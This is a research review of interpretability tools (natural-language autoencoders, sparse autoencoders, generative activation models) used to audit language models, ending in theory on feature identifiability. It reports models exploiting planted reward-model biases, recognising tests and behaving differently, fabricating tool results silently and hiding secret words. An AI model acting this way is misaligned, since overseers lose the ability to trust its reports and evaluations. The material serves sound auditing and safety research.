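The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, it had to show in its report that the model knew its odd habits were documented errors of reward models, not just list the habits.

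Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary. Agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, ran the NLA on the response and found the phrase "known reward model biases" in the explanations. The NLA helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

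SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had latents for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. Whether an SAE helps depends heavily on its training data. In earlier experiments, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the misaligned model's training data, but failed with an SAE whose data left out the invented documents. Learning a latent for a concept does not reduce an SAE's training loss if the concept never appears in its training activations, so an SAE trained on other text is at a disadvantage.

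If the documents are included, the SAE may work mainly as a search engine that leads the auditor to the incriminating text. In a real audit, the auditor also may not know which text to include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text.

The verbalizer still had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on the documents. Its mention of the Oxford paper could therefore have come from its own weights rather than the activation, so the result is weaker evidence that the motive was readable in a single activation. The source may not matter to an auditor, since the target learned about the paper either way.

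The choice of layer also helped the NLA. Earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias in a layer just before the model's midpoint, and the researchers used that layer. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have earlier research to guide this choice.

Agents using ordinary text search did very well when they could search only the pretraining data, the large body of text from the first stage. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they looked mainly at data from the later stage. The NLA raised the win rate here, but a better search strategy might have done so too.

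### Unspoken awareness of a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

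For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 referred to a test or benchmark. This rule magnifies small error rates. If 1% of explanations mentioned a test by mistake, independently of one another, the share of transcripts wrongly counted as aware would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The actual rate on a sample of coding sessions from real use was 2 in 50. Both sessions were about designing evaluations, so chance errors were rare.

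Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers made three changes that should affect its awareness:

- **Tests or real use.** The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic gives rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.
- **Steering.** The researchers added or subtracted a vector computed from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. The measured rate rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
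- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that the NLA may detect only how artificial a prompt looks, and this objection also applies to the comparison with real use. One explanation that counted as aware was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). The steering result shows that the NLA can detect a representation of testing when researchers add one, but it does not show that the same representation caused the unsteered readings.

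The method can also miss the model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. The 50 tokens seldom fell within the relevant passage, and even explanations of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model is aware. They acknowledge that a linear probe or a follow-up question to the model might also detect awareness, and that both would take much less compute.

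### Hidden knowledge, hints and fabrications

Bazzani and Mossing designed auditing tests with known answers. Some check whether an NLA can reveal knowledge that a model has but can't state. For these, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books and essays by learners of English. The tasks were to identify the blogger's age group, the period when the book was written and the essay writer's native language.

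Bazzani and Mossing put each question to Qwen in 32 different wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than when given the text. The activations therefore contained information that Qwen didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model than the one being audited might not need the NLA, but there is no stronger model to use when auditing the strongest ones.

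Each trial of the hint test used 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen chose a wrong answer, the researchers removed the misleading square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the mistake. A language model then tried to judge the same thing from the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last square.

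For the fabrication test, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. The explanations sometimes included phrases that indicated the fabrication, such as "mock license records". For transcripts with no fabrication, only about 1% of explanations wrongly indicated it. But the results varied so much between training seeds that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs.

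Two changes to the NLA improved its results on some tasks. Giving the verbalizer activations from many layers helped it reveal words that researchers had trained some models to keep secret. Adding a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens helped it identify when a book was written, but made little difference on other tasks.

Averaging neighbouring activations hid the secret words, which were most visible at the start of the model's turn. But it made fabrications easier to detect, as long as the average didn't extend beyond the invented passage.

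The last 50 training steps included a factuality reward to reduce false claims. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the source text and several continuations of it. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear loss on the other tests was in detecting injected concepts.

Using such a reward throughout training made the explanations vague. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout described a "likely university setting". Such vague descriptions are more often true but less useful. The short final phase made the explanations only slightly vaguer.

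Longer training lowered the scores for mathematical methods and the dating of books. The scores for hint influence and bloggers' ages stayed roughly flat after the first 100 steps, and changes to the NLA did not improve them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little of this information, or that the reconstruction reward may favour other details. For hints, the verbalizer would have to convey what Qwen would have answered without the square, and the activation may not contain that information.

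### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this kind of counterfactual question on thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. They looked for surprising responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code with a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

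Each test item described a behaviour and an edit to the prompt. An agent read the original transcript and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15.

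The table gives the AUC on 1,294 items for Gemma 3 27B, with three different models as the agent:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini perform considerably worse. Allowing more tool calls or more tokens per call did not help, and the result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues also had a model try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either.

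The agents did use the interpretability tools, but in one case an agent drew the wrong conclusion from the output. A user asked what goals Twitch streamers set for their channels, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for one of Gemma's other tools. The NLA explanations listed famous streamers, and xQc is a famous streamer, so the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. It predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it removed the behaviour.

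The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the explanations stated the causal link for only three. Hints of a link were common, but they predicted the answer less well than the transcript did, and combining them with the transcript barely improved the prediction.

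The NLA also made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that changed little, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered.

The auditing game was easier for these tools in one respect. Narrow training had given the model a motive that appeared nowhere in the conversation, so any mention of reward models stood out. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, the cause was in the transcript, and the agent had to work out which of many details mattered. They point out that their test covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal. They also barred the agents from steering or changing activations, since this would come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict.

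NLAs can also help researchers form hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

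Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model could have guessed such causes without an NLA. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behaviour and model. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, if good guesses are easy to produce, the harder task is deciding which one is right, and none of the tools helped with that.

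### Where SAEs have helped

SAEs have helped to check NLA explanations. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that answer. They tested this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributed to the output. Latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and the earlier answer influenced the output more than the calculator's result did.

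SAEs also take little enough compute that researchers might apply them to every token while a model is training, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider infeasible with NLAs. Linear probes take little compute too, but someone has to choose what each probe should detect, whereas an SAE can reveal a property that nobody thought to look for.

*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses SAEs to explore collections of text. The researchers run all the texts through one language model, and each SAE latent acts as a tag that shows whether a text has some property. To compare two collections, they look for tags that are more common in one than the other. A language model then turns the largest differences into hypotheses and checks them against the texts.

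Researchers using an SAE method found that Grok 4 was more likely than other leading models to point out ambiguities in a question. The method used 3.5 million tokens to compare three models with their competitors, while a method that used only a language model took 25.3 million and found smaller differences on average. The SAE method also found unusual combinations that the researchers had planted in a large collection, such as Croatian text full of emojis. A language model that read the whole collection did not find them reliably.

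This can work even if the latents are not the units in which any model computes. The texts can come from a different model than the one that reads them, and a misleading tag does little harm if a later check rejects it. Some uses depend more on the tags themselves. For example, when the researchers grouped tweets using only latents related to sentiment or emotion, the groups did not match human labels.

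## Whether activations can be interpreted without structural assumptions

A structural assumption is a claim about the form of activations that a method fixes before it sees any data. An SAE, for example, assumes sparse sums of directions. Luo and colleagues offer the GLP as a way to avoid such assumptions. Their case is one version of a more general argument:

1. Nobody has shown that activations are sparse sums of concept directions.
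2. A method that assumes this form reports it whether or not it is there.
3. Generative models can fit activations without assuming it.
4. Researchers should therefore interpret networks with generative models instead.

The conclusion follows only with the further premise that a model of how activations are distributed also shows what they consist of. That premise is the weakest part of the argument, but the stated premises need qualifying too.

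### The strong feature hypothesis

Whether the first premise is right depends on how much the sparse description is supposed to cover. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, accepts that networks represent many properties as directions. But he doubts the stronger claims that everything a network represents is a direction and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. Together, these claims imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. Some safety proposals depend on this because they involve listing every feature and checking whether it is safe.

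Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. One of his objections is that a larger set of features can be a worse explanation. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large SAE may instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". These latents obscure the fact that colour and shape are separate variables.

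Another objection is that a network may use variables with no counterpart in the text. A program that repeats a step often keeps a counter, and a network might do the same. The counter could have its own direction and a precise role, but its meaning would not be clear from the texts that activate it most. Smith found a milder version of this problem in small Pythia models. Some latents tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular grammatical task, but the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific.

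Smith takes his deepest objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may contain an explicit representation of the board, but it still has to use that representation to choose a move. If using it required a second explicit representation, using the second would require a third, and so on without end. At some point the program must act in accordance with a rule, such as how knights move, without any part that represents the rule. Smith calls this tacit representation.

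Tacit representation is also a problem for the alternatives to SAEs. If some of a network's knowledge exists only in how its weights transform activations, then GLPs and NLAs, like SAEs, can't recover it from a single activation.

One reader replied that existing techniques can't distinguish a network that doesn't use directions from one whose directions people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure that clearly serves the computation but doesn't fit the hypothesis would count against it, and gave the weekday circles as an example. He added that strong versions of the hypothesis predict a true set of features that a large enough SAE should settle on, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Some SAEs have since recovered nearly all the true features of artificial data, but SAEs trained on real models with different random seeds often learn different features.

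In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. He thinks the regress rules out any version in which every feature has a human meaning. He remains sceptical of the weaker claim that networks compute with directions, whatever those directions mean, but it seems more defensible to him.

The first premise is therefore right that the strong hypothesis is unproven. The hypothesis could still be true, and there is good evidence that many properties are represented as directions.

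### Whether an SAE reports sparsity regardless

A TopK encoder returns at most k active latents for any input, including random noise, so a sparse code is not evidence that the activation was sparse. The second premise is right to this extent. But researchers can also measure an SAE's reconstruction error and compare its latents across seeds and with those of randomised controls, and the SAE can do badly on any of these tests.

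Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary provide another check. An SAE trained on one layer of GPT-2 satisfied them on that layer but violated them on other layers, with larger violations on more distant layers. The test can therefore detect when a dictionary doesn't suit the data, but not whether the data is sparse, because a dictionary can be optimal for data of any kind.

Dorrell also derived conditions on what an optimal dictionary may leave out. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors. The missing labrador feature is zero whenever the dog latent is inactive, so tilting the dog direction towards the labrador direction lowers the loss, even if the two are perpendicular in the network. The assumption can therefore distort a latent because a feature is missing from the dictionary.

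### A distribution does not determine its parts

Suppose a generative model fits the activations perfectly. It might still not tell us which concepts they contain.

Let x₁ be the strength of "French" in an activation and x₂ the strength of "legal", and suppose they are independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is

p(x₁, x₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2)

Now rotate the axes by 45°:

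u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

An activation with French at 2 and legal at 0 has u = 1.41 and v = −1.41. Since u² + v² = x₁² + x₂², the density has the same formula in the new coordinates, and u and v are also independent standard normal variables. Both pairs of axes therefore describe the data equally well, and more samples would not help choose between them.

A perfect GLP would not settle the matter either. For this density, the best prediction of the velocity at noise level t is

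û = (2t − 1)/((1 − t)² + t²) × z_t

The formula multiplies z_t by a number that depends only on t, so it treats every direction alike. If one of the GLP's neurons lined up with "French", the cause would have to be the GLP's architecture, its initial weights or the course of its training.

Statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it by counting equations. The covariances of a Gaussian distribution with mean zero determine it completely. In 768 dimensions there are 295,296 covariances, including variances, which is too few to determine the 589,824 unknown entries of the matrix that mixes 768 components into an activation.

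The ambiguity matters only for some uses of a generative model. The model's density shows which activations are likely, which is enough to correct a steered activation but not to name the concepts in an activation.

### When the distribution does help

Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and this can be enough to identify their components. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for independent variables whose mixture produced the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues review when it works for linear mixtures. The components must be independent, at most one may be Gaussian, and the mixing must be invertible, with as many components as observed variables in the basic case. The data then determines the components, except for their order, sign and scale.

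Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the least Gaussian directions because a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. A direction that mixes two components therefore tends to look more Gaussian than one that follows a single component.

A good generative model might preserve this information. But a researcher who uses it to find concepts assumes that the concepts are independent and add linearly. French and legal subject matter may well be correlated in the training text, and a network in superposition has more concepts than dimensions.

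Dropping linearity makes things much worse. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can take any form. (The journal version appeared in 1999.) Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying construction to Darmois in 1952. It replaces one variable with

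g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

For height and weight, for example, the function g gives a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often at each height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together determine the person's weight. We could equally start with weight and compute a height percentile, or start with some combination of height and weight. Each choice gives a pair of independent variables that accounts for the data completely.

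Assuming that the original components are non-Gaussian doesn't help, because further transformations can give the false components any distribution. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the result as absurd, since any observed variable could be considered an independent component. The result applies only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as the colour of an object, changes only one part of it. The theorem states that for two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible functions can mix every factor into every other while leaving the joint distribution unchanged.

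For two independent factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, one such function converts each value to the matching point on a bell curve, rotates the pair by 45° and converts the results back. It turns (0.9, 0.5) into (0.82, 0.18). The new factors are also independent and uniformly distributed, but changing either original factor changes both new ones. A method that uses only the data can't determine which pair produced it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this holds even with infinite data.

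Locatello and colleagues conclude that finding the true factors requires assumptions about both the method and the data, and that researchers should state these assumptions. They leave open that it can be done in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without labels. The models were image autoencoders, so the figures don't transfer to language models, but SAEs are similarly sensitive to the random seed.

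### How sparsity removes the ambiguity

In the "French" and "legal" example, each strength could instead be zero on 90% of inputs and follow a bell curve on the rest. If the two strengths are independent, 81% of activations are at the origin, 18% lie on one of the two axes and 1% lie elsewhere. A plot of the activations then looks like a cross, and the rotated axes no longer fit it.

| | French and legal axes | Axes rotated by 45° |
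|---|---|---|
| Average number of nonzero coordinates | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| L1 penalty for French at 2, legal at 0 (λ = 1) | 2 | 2.83 |
| Average L1 penalty if both strengths were standard normal | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The strengths here can be negative, unlike an SAE's latents. The penalty is lowest for the original axes when the data is sparse, but it is the same for any axes under the normal distribution in the last row. In that case, something else, such as the random seed, would have to determine which axes an SAE learns.

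Sparse data can also lead an SAE to the wrong axes. Suppose the network computes with u and v, but the text nearly always makes them equal or opposite. The activations then form the same cross along x₁ and x₂, and an SAE will return x₁ and x₂. It may reconstruct the activations perfectly and find the same directions from every seed, but those directions describe a regularity in the text, not the variables the network uses. Sparsity helps only if the network's own variables are the sparse ones.

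Theorems about when sparse methods recover the true features don't remove this condition. As Dorrell notes, much of this work assumes that particular sparse features produced the data, then proves when a method will find them. Such proofs provide no evidence that the assumption holds for a language model.

### Looking beyond single activations

The distribution of single activations leaves out their order and their effects. Either can remove the ambiguity, even when the variables are Gaussian.

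Suppose "French" persists through a text, so that its strengths at neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.9, while "legal" fluctuates more and has a correlation of 0.1. If the two vary independently over time, the present strength of one tells us nothing about the next strength of the other. The rotated variables don't have this property, because the correlation between u at one token and v at the next is

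½(0.1 − 0.9) = −0.4

Only the original axes, among all rotations, bring this correlation to zero in both directions. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe identifiability results of this kind for linear mixtures and, under further conditions, for nonlinear mixtures. A standard SAE and a GLP both discard this information by treating tokens separately. Using it requires other assumptions, namely that concepts evolve independently and at different rates.

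The network's later layers can also help identify the axes. Suppose a neuron in one of these layers computes ReLU(x₁ − 1). Changing x₂ doesn't affect it, but changing u or v can. An experiment on the network could therefore identify x₁ even though the density can't. But if other neurons depend on many other directions, there may be no single correct set of axes.

Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of information when they break down a network's weights instead of its activations. They also assume sparsity, but in the network's mechanisms, arguing that a network that used all its mechanisms equally on every input would have no separable parts to find. They acknowledge that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in real networks.

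### What each method still assumes

Luo and colleagues' statement that a GLP imposes no structural assumptions is too strong. They are right that it is not limited to linear structure, and they point out that the diffusion loss works with any architecture, so researchers can change the network without changing the objective. The table includes the GLP, an SAE, an SAE chosen for its minimum description length (MDL-SAE), a mixture of local Gaussian patches and an NLA.

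| Method | What it assumes | Where the assumption enters | How it could be caught failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation is a sum of a few directions | The linear decoder and the limit on active latents | Different seeds give different latents, or one variable needs many |
| MDL-SAE | The shortest code has the most meaningful parts | The choice of code, including which latents it treats as independent | An equally reasonable code selects a different dictionary |
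| Local Gaussian patches | Activations form clouds that vary in a few directions | The shape and number of the regions, and the directions in each | The model gives new activations low probability, or generates points in empty places such as the centre of a ring |
| GLP, noise process | Noise hides details that the model can safely replace | The rescaling of activations and the amount of noise | A correction removes information that a probe could read beforehand |
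| GLP, single tokens | An activation's context can be ignored | The training data, which treats tokens separately | A correction makes an activation typical in general but wrong for its text |
| GLP, meta-neurons | Important concepts are on a chosen list and fit in single units | The labelled tasks that pick the units | Different seeds give different units, or a concept needs several |
| NLA, starting point | Claude's summaries mention what the target represents | The warm start | Different summaries lead to different claims with the same FVE |
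| NLA, text | Words can express an activation's content | The explanation, which is the reconstructor's only information | A probe recovers something that the explanations omit |

Some of these failures have already occurred. The features an SAE learns change with the random seed, an NLA that started from false summaries reached nearly the same FVE as an ordinary one, and probes have recovered digits that explanations left out.

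The GLP's noise process introduces an assumption through a step that seems purely technical. Luo and colleagues rescale each coordinate separately before adding noise, so the result depends on the coordinate axes, which need not mean anything in the residual stream.

If two independent variables with standard deviations of 3 and 1 lie along the coordinate axes, rescaling gives both a standard deviation of 1. If they lie along the diagonals, each coordinate has a variance of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and dividing by √5 leaves the variables with standard deviations of 1.34 and 0.45. Under the Gaussian formula for noise level 0.5, 71% of an edit in the narrower direction survives in the first case and 41% in the second, even though the activations differ only by a rotation. Training a GLP on rotated activations would test how much this matters in practice.

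Using meta-neurons brings back an assumption much like the one Smith criticises in SAEs. High scores for single units show that some concepts fit in one unit, but people chose the concepts, and the search did not target any that no single unit represents. The assumption is about how to interpret the GLP and isn't needed to train it.

### Stated assumptions and flexible models

Defenders of sparse methods can reply that a stated assumption is easier to test than a hidden one. We know what an SAE's loss rewards, so Dorrell could work out which oddities it would produce in any data. It is much harder to work out what a diffusion model with billions of parameters will tend to learn beyond the density itself.

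Dorrell doesn't treat this as a reason to keep the sparse assumption. He thinks we need tools that separate what an SAE imposes from what is present in the network before we can judge whether networks really use linear features in superposition. He also hopes for alternatives with *more realistic* assumptions, a more modest goal than making no assumptions.

Supporters of flexible models can reply that researchers can only test for the alternatives they have thought of. Smith points to the history of deep learning, in which models that learned their own structure repeatedly outperformed models whose designers had prescribed it. He cites Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that the contents of minds are too complex for simple theories.

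The comparison is a stronger argument for using flexible models for prediction than for interpretation. Researchers can tell whether removing an assumption helped a language model predict text by checking whether its loss fell. In the rotation example, a GLP can reach the lowest possible loss without determining what the concepts are. Luo and colleagues did find that better GLPs had better single units, but they needed labelled concepts to measure this.

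It is also unclear whether flexible models have been better at revealing things researchers did not expect. SAEs helped researchers find the weekday circle and the curve for counting characters, neither of which matches the assumption that a concept is one direction. NLAs have also led to unforeseen hypotheses, such as one about why Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages. The GLP has had less chance to reveal something new, because Luo and colleagues used labelled tasks to select the meta-neurons they examined.

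### A working tool or a claim about networks

A sparse prior can be useful even if it is false. Engineers describe a square wave as a sum of sine waves, although the circuit that produced it may only switch on and off. The description is accurate and helps predict how a filter will change the signal, but it would be a mistake to look for a separate part of the circuit that produces each sine wave.

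Smith similarly thinks SAEs are useful for approximation and exploration rather than for finding a model's true variables. A researcher can use a latent to form a hypothesis, then test it by changing the prompt, searching the training data or intervening on the network.

The claim that the network itself consists of sparse features needs more evidence. The features should recur across seeds and reasonable changes to the loss, and they should predict the effects of interventions better than rival descriptions. Claiming that these features are a complete description also requires showing that what the dictionary leaves out plays no important part in the computation.

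The difference matters most when a search finds nothing. If the dictionary is only a tool for exploration, failing to find a latent for deception gives little reassurance. That particular SAE may have missed it through an accident of training, or the model may represent deception tacitly or in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.
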